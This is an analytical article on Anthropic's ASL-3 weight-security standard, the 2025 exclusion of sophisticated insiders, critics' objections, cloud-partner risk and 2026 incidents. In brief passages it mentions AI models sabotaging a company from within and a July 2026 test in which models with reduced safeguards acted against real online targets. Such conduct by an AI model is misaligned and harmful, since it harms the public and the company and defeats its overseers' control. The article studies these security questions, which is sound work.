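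The clearest sign of progress came on 31 August 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Data can then leave only by routes that someone has permitted, which should leave fewer routes to measure and cap. Anthropic has not published how long it would take to copy any of its models, or a target for that time. It could give a minimum, such as a number of days, without revealing a model's size or a connection's speed.

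### Isolated networks

In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no outside connections. It saw bandwidth controls as a step in that direction, since a company that knows exactly what has to leave its systems can more easily cut the remaining connections.

Anthropic began to explore isolated networks in 2026. *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, shows that in February it was considering a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security, to learn how much such conditions would slow down its staff. In April it chose the project and promised an inventory of the necessary components, with a first estimate of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the deadline to 30 September to free people for more immediate security work. It added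 that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and run work in them to measure the loss in productivity. It had completed the inventory and begun implementing the listed controls. It had not focused on the physical security in the original plan, but judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It also planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", a marked change from its view in May.

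Running a model in isolation is probably easier than doing research in isolation, because a finished model only has to receive questions and send answers. But if it serves customers on the internet, its environment can't be fully airgapped. It needs at least one narrow connection to the outside, and Anthropic would still have to decide how much data that connection may carry.

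## Drawing the line on insiders, May 2025

A limit on outgoing data slows down both dishonest employees and outside hackers, but the ASL-3 Security Standard treats the two differently. On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the standard no longer requires it to protect the weights from employees who can get access to the systems that process them.

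### The footnote before and after

The standard's list of attackers in scope has included "internal employees" since October 2024, and a footnote to those words specifies how far the protection goes. The footnote was unchanged from version 2.0 to version 2.1, but Anthropic replaced most of it in version 2.2.

| Part of the footnote | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Most insider risk" | "Basic insider risk" |
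| Out of scope | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of "basic" | None | The insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights |
| Definition of "sophisticated" | None | The insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access |
| Promise to improve | As part of preparing for ASL-4 | As part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

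Under the old wording, an insider was out of scope only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new wording puts "or" between the two descriptions, so an insider who fits either one is out of scope.

Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access, regardless of skill. An administrator who has never broken into a computer is a sophisticated insider if the job comes with access to the relevant servers, while a skilled hacker in the sales department without that access is a basic one.

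The two definitions also overlap, since someone who can request access but does not have it today fits both. Anthropic presumably meant to exclude this person, because otherwise the words about requesting access would have no effect.

The change is smaller than it looks for insiders who work for a state, because Anthropic had already excluded states that target it by compromising an insider in the main text of version 2.0. The old footnote seemed to bring some of these insiders back into scope by excluding only the highly sophisticated ones. Version 2.2 removes the contradiction by excluding them all.

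### Three employees and a stolen account

Suppose three Anthropic employees each try to steal the weights. One is an accountant with no access to the systems that process the weights, one is a researcher who can request access for a few hours, and one is an administrator with standing access. The table shows how both texts apply to these employees and to three cases in which someone else is behind the theft.

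| Who attempts the theft | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant | In scope | In scope |
| The researcher | In scope, as part of "most insider risk" | Out of scope |
| The administrator | In scope, as part of "most insider risk" | Out of scope |
| A criminal who hijacks the researcher's account | In scope | In scope |
| A criminal group that bribes the researcher | In scope | Unclear |
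| A government that recruits the accountant | Unclear | Out of scope |

The old text did not guarantee protection against the researcher and the administrator, because Anthropic promised to reduce only "most" insider risk. But employees with access to the weights are best placed to steal them, so Anthropic would have struggled to argue that it had dealt with most of the risk if it had left these people out.

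The criminal who hijacks the researcher's account stays in scope. The standard covers criminal hackers whatever route they take, and the exclusion for risk "from an insider" does not apply because the criminal is not an insider. Anthropic evidently read it this way when it activated the standard, since it counted password theft among the attacks it had prepared for.

Bribery is harder to classify because the criminal group paying the bribe is in scope, but the person who copies the weights is a sophisticated insider and so out of scope. Anthropic had considered a similar case, since its list of attack routes includes coercing employees to help, but it did not say which rule applies when an attacker in scope works through such an insider.

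### Two-party control after the change

Anthropic's main control on access to the weights, two-party control, restrains people whom the standard no longer requires the company to guard against. It applies to those who request access, and under the new definition anyone who can make such a request is a sophisticated insider.

Anthropic still needs the control to deal with stolen accounts, but that is easier than stopping a dishonest researcher, because the colleague has to notice only that the researcher did not make the request. A dishonest researcher's request is real, so the colleague has to judge whether a trusted workmate has an honest purpose, and someone has to watch what the researcher does next.

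Better access management doesn't bring anyone back into scope either. If Anthropic withdrew the administrator's standing access and required a request each time, its security would improve, but the administrator would still be a sophisticated insider.

The exclusion did not require Anthropic to relax any control. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, still on its website in May 2026, include simulated insider attacks and a programme that encourages staff to report risks. When Anthropic activated the standard, it also required its cloud partners to have protections against insider threats. These measures may well work against the researcher and the administrator, but Anthropic no longer has to show that they do.

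### Anthropic's justification

Anthropic argued in the last lines of the version 2.2 changelog that neither of the two capability thresholds that call for ASL-3 security warrants protection against the insiders it had excluded.

For CBRN-3, the threshold for helping amateurs build weapons, Anthropic's argument has three steps:

1. The danger comes from large numbers of people using a model that has no working safeguards.
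2. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. A universal jailbreak is a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, and anyone who learns it can use it.
3. Only a "relatively small number" of employees might be capable of stealing the model, so they do not significantly affect the level of risk.

Anthropic wrote that the danger at AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, generally does not depend on theft. The company was more concerned about AI systems sabotaging it from within.

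These reasons differ from the one in the policy's main text, where Anthropic excludes states and the best-resourced groups because a model that needs only ASL-3 should not make them much more dangerous. That reason makes sense for a government that already employs weapons scientists, but not for an engineer with no knowledge of biology, whom the model might help as much as it would help any other amateur. So only the changelog's reasons support excluding insiders.

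The third step of the CBRN-3 argument is weak as it stands, because the risk of theft depends on how likely each possible thief is to succeed as well as on how many there are. A hundred employees who can reach the weights might be a greater threat than thousands of criminals who cannot.

### How many people are out of scope

Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier argued for upload limits, published objections on 23 May 2025, the day after the activation. One was that nobody outside Anthropic knew what share of its employees the exclusion covered.

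The uncertainty comes from the phrase "systems that process model weights", which Anthropic did not explain. Greenblatt guessed that it covers every way of working with the weights except through a restricted interface that the company is very confident is secure. If so, a large share of the technical staff might be out of scope. A researcher who runs experiments on the servers that hold a model, but has no permission to copy it, is a sophisticated insider on a literal reading because those servers process weights. The same researcher is a basic insider if the phrase means permission to handle the weights themselves.

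Anthropic's staff have not clarified the term "insiders". Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) set off a dispute over whether it includes people at the cloud companies that run Claude. Habryka had understood the exclusion of insiders to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that including cloud companies would raise this to 2,000 to 3,000. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that most of the people covered would be inside the company, and doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

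Karnofsky then explained that he had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights, though this was his personal understanding and not an official ruling. He was not sure, "even after asking around", why the policy was worded differently. If an employee who defends the exclusion cannot explain its wording, outsiders have little chance of working out whom it covers.

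Greenblatt was therefore right that the size of the change is unknown, although this does not show that it is large. Anthropic could largely answer the objection by publishing the approximate share of employees who count as sophisticated insiders, which would be of little use to a thief.

### Criminals who use an employee's access

Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against organised cybercrime if many employees were out of scope, because criminals commonly hack an employee and then use that person's access. Anthropic itself had ranked the compromise of an insider's device as its highest risk a year earlier.

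The strength of the objection depends on when the hijacker strikes. Before the researcher has access to the weights, two-party control makes that access harder for a hijacker to get than for the researcher. A company could stop most hijackers at this stage without being able to stop a dishonest researcher.

A hijacker could wait until a colleague has approved the researcher's access for a genuine task, then use the researcher's laptop and permissions to do almost anything the researcher could. Anthropic then has to rely on narrow permissions, monitoring and limits on outgoing data, which must be strong enough to stop someone who already has approved access.

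So the standard still requires some of the protection that the exclusion appears to remove, because Anthropic cannot meet its commitment to guard against criminals by trusting every approved account. The exclusion matters more for theft that depends on being a real employee, such as persuading a colleague to approve a false request or carrying a storage device out of the building.

### Employees as a check on security

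Greenblatt also argues that one of the easiest ways for an employee who understands security to assess Anthropic's security is to think about how they would steal the weights themselves. If the standard does not aim to stop employees, they will find it harder to tell whether Anthropic is meeting it and to convince colleagues that something is wrong.

Suppose the researcher finds a simple way to copy a model without anyone noticing. Under version 2.0, this would have been good evidence that Anthropic was falling short of the standard, and the researcher could have reported it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer through the policy's channel for suspected breaches. Under version 2.2, the researcher would also have to show that a hijacker, or an employee without access, could do the same.

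This is a significant loss, because employees are among the few people who can see the controls. An employee can still report the weakness as an ordinary security problem, and Anthropic would have good reason to fix it. But it is now harder for the employee to call it a broken commitment.

### Do trusted employees need a standard?

In the later discussion, Karnofsky further defended the exclusion. People with authorised access are hard to guard against, and Karnofsky thought that guarding against them would add relatively little security at this level. The company already has selfish reasons to keep the group small and vet its members.

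Anthropic has such reasons, since a stolen model could help a competitor. But a public commitment is most useful where a company's interests might differ from the public's. Anthropic's interests may not lead it to spend as much on security as the public would want, because if a stolen model helped someone build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Anthropic also has a selfish reason to give more employees access, because restrictions slow down research.

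Karnofsky added that the main concern at this level of capability is individual terrorists or small groups, and that security which stops "most opportunistic attackers" is enough to contain that threat. The same phrase appears in the ASL-2 Security Standard, so this defence, taken literally, would make most of the ASL-3 Security Standard unnecessary. Karnofsky may have been speaking loosely, and also said that Anthropic would still treat theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

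RAND's report on securing model weights put more emphasis on insiders. A commenter on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quoted the report, which makes reducing the risk from insiders, such as company employees, a key goal of the third of its five security levels. Anthropic had committed to following the report only "where appropriate", so it was free to exclude insiders, but RAND did not make that choice for a middle level of security.

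Guarding against trusted staff is burdensome, which may be the best practical argument for leaving them out of the standard. Greenblatt accepted that strong security can make research less efficient. In a strict system, a randomly chosen colleague might have to inspect all the code and commands that a researcher wants to run on the weights, which could greatly slow a team that runs experiments all day. Anthropic did not mention this burden in the changelog, however, and argued only that the protection was unnecessary.

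### If stolen weights spread

Greenblatt was most sympathetic to Anthropic on CBRN-3, and thought there was a defensible case that the new standard was strong enough for that threshold. The narrower objection here was that as models become more valuable, people have more reasons unrelated to weapons to steal them. A model stolen for money could later spread widely and become more dangerous as people found better ways to draw out its abilities.

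This is a good reply to the second step of Anthropic's argument, which compares how likely a jailbreak and a theft are to give many people a model without safeguards. That comparison leaves out how long they would have the model. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks, but nobody can take back a leaked model.

A leaked model that stayed useful for two years would provide unguarded access for 52 times as long as a jailbreak that worked for two weeks. If both reached the same number of people, Anthropic would have to expect more than 52 such jailbreaks per leak for jailbreaks to be the larger source of access.

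These figures are only illustrative, and some considerations favour Anthropic. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, while running a leaked model of several terabytes takes expensive hardware. If a thief sells the weights to one company, thousands of amateurs don't get them, and the buyer would probably want to keep them secret. Anthropic's argument is therefore plausible if the theft stays contained, but much weaker if the thief publishes the weights or the buyer loses control of them.

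Greenblatt did not regard the immediate danger as extreme. Greenblatt guessed that the models of May 2025 would cause about 50,000 expected deaths a year if they had no safeguards at all. Temporarily weaker security for Claude Opus 4 did not seem "that big of a deal" to Greenblatt, who noted that other companies had made weaker security commitments. Greenblatt thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need ASL-3 but had much worse protections.

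### A "minor revision"

On its website, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The edit was short, but the size of its effect depends on how many employees it covers.

Greenblatt accused Anthropic of weakening the standard "quietly", and the timing raised the suspicion that the company had not been meeting the old version. But Greenblatt credited Anthropic with keeping a public log of changes and explaining them. Anthropic had also posted a marked-up copy of the policy, so readers could compare the two versions line by line.

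The website summary accurately states which groups Anthropic excluded, but it does not define "sophisticated insiders". Someone who read only the summary would probably imagine unusually skilled spies. A footnote in the policy says the term covers any employee who can request access. Anthropic disclosed the change but made it sound narrower than it was.

### AI research and the wait for ASL-4

Anthropic's reasoning is least convincing for AI R&D-4. At this threshold, the policy requires only the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects models from theft and unauthorised access. If theft is not the main danger, this choice needs another explanation.

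Controls on trusted insiders may also help against a model that tries to sabotage the company, which gave Anthropic a reason to keep those insiders in scope. A model doing a junior researcher's job might well have the same access, so checks that could catch a dishonest researcher would also help catch the model. Anthropic did address sabotage separately, by requiring a written case about misaligned aims. But excluding these insiders removed one requirement that could have led it to build protections against both dishonest staff and sabotage by models.

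Greenblatt argued that theft matters at this threshold too. A model that can replace junior researchers would also be fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks. Greenblatt guessed that it might speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.5. A reckless or hostile developer that stole it could make faster progress on its own dangerous models.

The Security Standard also has to be adequate for the most capable model it covers, and it applies from when a model reaches AI R&D-4 until a model reaches a threshold that requires ASL-4. For research ability, that threshold is AI R&D-5. Greenblatt thought Anthropic might not have to strengthen its security until AI was making research something like five times faster, and perhaps later if measurements lagged behind. Greenblatt suggested requiring ASL-4 security from AI R&D-4 onwards.

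The factor of five looks too high for Anthropic's definition, which sets AI R&D-5 at two years of normal progress in one year. That progress includes growth in computing power. If computing power kept growing at its usual rate, better algorithms and other software improvements would have to come about 2.7 times as fast as normal to make up the rest. A model that helps states' weapons programmes could also trigger ASL-4 earlier. The period that worried Greenblatt might therefore be shorter than the factor of five implies, but it would still include models much more useful to a thief than one that had just reached AI R&D-4.

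The exclusion was also Anthropic's second reduction in planned security for such models in 44 days. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic had stopped expecting them to need protection against theft by states, though it still promised to address most insider risk. From 14 May, the required security covered neither targeted attacks by states nor theft by the employees closest to the weights.

Anthropic could have applied the narrower insider commitment to CBRN-3 and the broader one to AI R&D-4. This would have fitted its argument about amateurs and jailbreaks, and it would not have affected the release of Opus 4, which needed ASL-3 only because of weapons risks.

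The gap that Greenblatt described had not appeared by February 2026, when Anthropic still placed Claude Opus 4.6 below AI R&D-4. That month, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the system of rising security requirements. Anthropic explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had once hoped to work with governments on safeguards for more capable models, because one company would find those safeguards difficult to achieve alone.

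## Judging whether the standard was met

Anthropic decides for itself whether it meets the ASL-3 Security Standard. Its full argument is in the internal Safeguards Report, so outsiders have to rely on the evidence summary the company published when it activated the standard.

### Who signs off

Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether that report was convincing, and only had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. They also had to reapprove the safeguards every year. Version 3.0 replaced this procedure nine months after the activation, so the first reapproval may never have been required.

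Anthropic published more of its argument for meeting the ASL-3 Deployment Standard than for meeting the Security Standard. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it believed its measures against misuse met the Deployment Standard, and it referred readers to a separate report for the full case. The part on security has no such statement or reference. Anthropic describes its controls there and matches them to the policy's criteria, but never writes that it is "highly protected" against the attackers in scope. It had presumably reached that conclusion, since it activated the Security Standard, and it could have said so without revealing details of the controls that it has good reason to keep secret.

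### Threat model and certifications

Outside partners checked Anthropic's list of attack routes, so the company is less likely to have overlooked an obvious one. But Anthropic did not name the partners or publish their findings. It also promised to reassess the risks as often as changes in the threats require, which is sensible but sets no deadline for a review.

The report describes the excluded attackers more broadly than the policy does. The policy excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state, while the report excludes all "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors". Security professionals use that term for skilled groups that stay inside a victim's systems for a long time, and there may be more than ten of them. The policy is binding, but someone who read only the report might think Anthropic had promised less.

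As evidence that it follows existing guidance, Anthropic listed four certifications, all of which required audits:

- For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, not just on one day.
- ISO 27001 requires an organised way of finding security risks, giving people responsibility for them and correcting failures.
- ISO 42001 applies a similar approach to managing AI systems.
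- For CSA STAR Level 2, an assessor compares a company's cloud security with a list of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

These certifications are good evidence that Anthropic runs its security programme in an orderly way, but weak evidence that its model weights are safe from theft, because none of them tests whether a criminal group could steal a particular file. They also can't show that security improved between ASL-2 and ASL-3, since the ASL-2 standard already names SOC 2 as an example of outside validation. Anthropic did not explain how far it had followed RAND's report, the guidance on the policy's list that deals most directly with weights.

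### Staffing

In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, down from about 8 percent a year earlier. The company counted this as "fulfilling this commitment", since the policy expects roughly 5 to 10 percent.

The number of security staff may have risen even though their share of the company fell. If the two figures count the same kinds of work, the number rose as long as the whole company grew by more than about 54 percent. Anthropic did not publish the headcounts needed to check this. Either way, the share fell just as Anthropic was preparing for a harder standard.

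The share was also only slightly above 5 percent. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2 percent is 52 people, and hiring another 41 people outside security would push the share below 5 percent. Because the policy uses the word "roughly", a small dip would not clearly break it.

A staffing figure is useful because Anthropic either meets it or does not. But it doesn't measure how skilled the staff are or how many of them protect the weights, since the security team also protects customer data, offices and other company secrets.

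### Audits and simulated attacks

The audit criterion requires only plans. Anthropic described its plans and reported some completed work, so it appears to have met the criterion as written. The policy expects the plans to include three kinds of checking, which are more informative.

One is independent validation of the threat model and risk assessment. Besides the partners' review, outside auditors examined Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements that the company called important. Those suggestions are a sign of a serious audit, but auditing a design can only show whether the planned controls would address the threats, not whether staff installed them properly or whether they work.

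The policy also expects auditors to test a sample of the controls in operation. The SOC 2 auditors did this kind of testing, but Anthropic did not say how many of the ASL-3 controls they covered, and it did not report a separate test of the finished controls. This is the largest gap in the published evidence, and it matters more because Anthropic was still dealing with exceptions to its controls when it activated the standard.

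The remaining check is to have independent experts attack the systems. Anthropic regularly brings in penetration testers to try to break in, and it runs a bug bounty programme. These tests are the most direct evidence available, because the testers attempt what a thief would. If a skilled team with several weeks and an ordinary employee's laptop could not reach the weights, that would be strong evidence that the standard was met.

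Anthropic did not say whether any team had tried to reach the weights, how long the team had or how far it got. Even an excellent test result would apply only to that team and the systems it attacked, and a real thief can wait for somebody to make a mistake. Anthropic listed more frequent audits, risk assessments and penetration tests by outside experts among its next steps.

### Partners' systems

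The published evidence about partners' systems is one table row that lists controls partners "must" have, including penetration testing, audit logs, checks for software tampering, and separation between customers' systems.

The list shows what Anthropic asks of its partners, but not whether Amazon or Google complied, or whether Anthropic or an independent auditor checked. Anthropic may have good evidence that its contracts prevent it from sharing. Without that evidence, readers can't tell whether the weights are as safe on a partner's machines as on Anthropic's own, a question that was later disputed.

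### Was Anthropic in compliance before 14 May 2025?

The day after the activation, Greenblatt questioned whether Anthropic had broken its policy before it narrowed the standard. The answer depends partly on a date missing from the company's May 2025 report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Version 2.1 takes effect, still promising to address "most insider risk" |
| Not in the report | Anthropic concludes that it cannot rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
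| 14 May 2025 | Version 2.2 excludes insiders with access to systems that process weights |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4 and activates ASL-3 |
| 23 May 2025 | Greenblatt raises the question of compliance |

The policy required ASL-3 security once Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4. If Anthropic reached it before 14 May, the broader promise about insiders applied, and the company had to keep that promise or take interim measures. Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic's security met the new wording but not the old, and asked why else the company would have changed the wording.

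Greenblatt also listed ways in which Anthropic could have complied throughout:

- It may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. For example, it could have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until it changed the policy.
- An extra security assessment may have exposed a weakness at the last minute, and Anthropic may have used temporary measures until the change. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on such a late check.
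- Anthropic may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 after 14 May. The old wording would then never have applied to the model, but the company would have decided no more than eight days before the release. Greenblatt thought it would be especially bad if Anthropic had delayed its tests until the standard was lower.

To activate the standard, Anthropic had to set out which attackers it could stop, and it may simply have decided while doing so that the old footnote promised more than the danger justified. Anthropic gives a similar reason in the changelog. Dropping the promise therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic had broken it.

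Greenblatt's suspicion is reasonable, but the timing alone does not prove a breach. For there to have been one, Anthropic would have had to reach its conclusion before 14 May, fall short of the old wording and fail to take adequate interim measures. The old promise covered only "most" insider risk, so the company could argue that it had complied.

Outsiders could answer much of the question if they knew when Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and when Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the Safeguards Report. It would also help to know which version of the policy the report used and what interim measures were in place. The notice that the policy required Anthropic to send to the US government may contain some of this evidence. Anthropic could publish the dates without helping anyone steal the model's weights.

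In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt predicted that Anthropic would avoid clear-cut breaches of procedure, and that decisions about subjective requirements would depend on what Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, thought was reasonable. "Highly protected" is a subjective requirement. Greenblatt wanted more outside auditing and public risk assessment before anyone relied on such policies to keep the public safe.

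Greenblatt also said he had other concerns about AI companies that he had not made public, because this sort of criticism takes so much time. Silence from outside experts is therefore weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises.

### Could a cloud company take the weights?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka made a more direct accusation in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The argument has four steps:

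1. The standard promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Anthropic's partners.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude from many data centres, so copies of the weights are on machines that these companies control.
3. With a senior executive's support, an espionage team could get physical control of such a machine, and a competent team could then extract the weights.
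4. The exclusion for about ten very well-resourced groups does not apply, because it concerns groups that can develop new kinds of attack, and this theft would not need one.

Habryka did not think such a theft was likely. Habryka estimated about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. A critic on Twitter replied that the theft would be a serious crime and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka answered that executives under pressure sometimes commit crimes, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

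The critic is probably right that the law deters these companies, and deterrence lowers the real risk. But Anthropic promised to be protected against attempts by certain groups, whether or not they were likely to try. Habryka objected mainly that the policy promised too much, and did not consider Anthropic's use of these data centres especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud companies, but he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka later reported a second, brief reply, in which Clinton wrote that the 14 May exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. The two replies are compatible, but the second weakens the first, because applying the standard everywhere gives no protection against people excluded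 from its scope.

Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who defended the exclusion of insiders, also replied that the scenario was out of scope. He and Habryka then disagreed about what "insider" meant. Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. Karnofsky thought it could include people at other companies who have authorised access, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka objected that, under that definition, Anthropic could send its weights to the head of a rival company without breaking the policy.

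Habryka's reading fits the text better. The footnote about insiders explains the words "internal employees", and the policy deals with partners under a separate criterion. But Karnofsky later limited sophisticated insiders to people with authorised access to the weights. This brought his reading closer to Habryka's, because it left out most people who work near the machines.

| Who takes the weights | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's later reading |
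|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic researcher with authorised access to the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A cloud company's employee with authorised access to the weights | In scope | Out of scope |
| A cloud company's technician who can reach the machines but has no authorised access to the weights | In scope | In scope |

The technician is the most important case because both readings require Anthropic to stop this person. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against everyone in scope, including such technicians. But he said the judgement belonged to others at the company, who knew more about how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still thought the claim was probably false.

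Another commenter supported Anthropic's side by citing Amazon's claim that Nitro, the system that runs its cloud servers, is designed so that none of its own staff can read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have often found ways around its protections, and pointed to an Anthropic paper describing what data centres would need to resist such people. Habryka took the paper as a sign that existing data centres did not yet meet those requirements.

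NCC Group's review is better evidence than a company's word, but it covers only one provider. Anthropic's paper is weaker evidence for Habryka's claim, since a company can recommend improvements that some of its partners have already made. An independent test at each provider, by people with a technician's access, would be much more informative than either.

Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the large cloud companies, use a word other than "insider", or at least define the term. Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy.

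### What version 3 requires

That next version was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Version 3.4 uses the same wording and no longer contains the list of attackers in and out of scope. Anthropic therefore ended the argument about what "insider" means by removing the list that required a definition.

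Habryka sympathised with both sides of the debate over the new version. In a comment quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it.

The new wording changes what would count as a failure. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that most attackers in scope would fail to steal the weights, whereas since February 2026 it has had to keep its measures at least as robust as before. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", but can't promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. If criminals used a new technique to steal a model, Anthropic could still have kept its promise as long as it had not weakened its defences.

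This promise is more honest in one respect, since no company can guarantee that its defences will always work, but it is less useful to the public because the standard was meant to stop theft.

Version 3.4 treats insiders mainly as a problem for the whole industry. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious staff with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. For models that could help amateurs build weapons, it recommends only precautions against "opportunistic theft", a lower aim than it set itself in 2025.

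### Who checks now

Anthropic now argues its case in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. They send the report to the board and the Trust after approving it, whereas version 2.2 required them to do so before going ahead. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only if Anthropic's argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create.

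Outside review of a Risk Report is required only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the Trust had not requested one when the August report came out.

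Version 3.4 keeps the yearly third-party review of procedures. Such a review could answer part of Greenblatt's question, since the order of Anthropic's decisions is a matter of procedure. Anthropic does not have to publish the review, and its log of policy updates up to 26 May 2026 includes no result.

Employees may be a better source of warnings. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting possible breaches and added a way for staff who were unsure to make informal enquiries. Under version 3.4, the company must investigate each report and update the board every quarter. If staff find a confirmed breach that seriously affects safety, the company must tell the board promptly but can choose whether to tell the public. The same version reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the complete Risk Report. At least 200 people must receive it, and other staff with ordinary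 clearance get a minimally redacted version.

### Gaps found in 2026

The August 2026 Risk Report shows how a company can overlook a gap in its own safeguards. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off both the blocking and the records that might have revealed the problem.

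Anthropic searched the conversations afterwards and found no clearly concerning misuse. The failure concerned the Deployment Standard, not the protection of weights, but it also bears on the security evidence. Anthropic had described these safeguards in the May 2025 report that also described its security controls, and for 11 months it did not notice that one of them was missing from a large part of its operations. It concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were now more likely, and raised its February risk assessment from "very low" to "low".

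A second incident was more relevant to the security standard. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

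The contractors did not take any weights, so the most important protection held. But they had unauthorised access for several weeks, and Anthropic found out because someone told the company. An attacker trying to steal the weights might have used that time to look for another weakness.

Anthropic also has to consider its own models as possible attackers, although the 2025 standard listed only groups of people. According to ai.rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute ran one test 122 times in July 2026 with several models, with some of the usual safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets online. The blog says such concerns led to changes in parts of the August report, including the appendix on weight security.

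### Goals for the next year

In its roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or models. This would cover some of the people whom Anthropic excluded from the standard in May 2025, namely researchers and administrators. The roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic has promised to report whether it meets them.

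Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. It has committed to giving such evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information. If that access includes security records, the evaluators could check some of the claims that outsiders have so far had to trust.

In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for the security of the systems that run on them, because it is building more data centres of its own. There it will depend less on the staff of cloud companies but will have to guard the machines against its own technicians.
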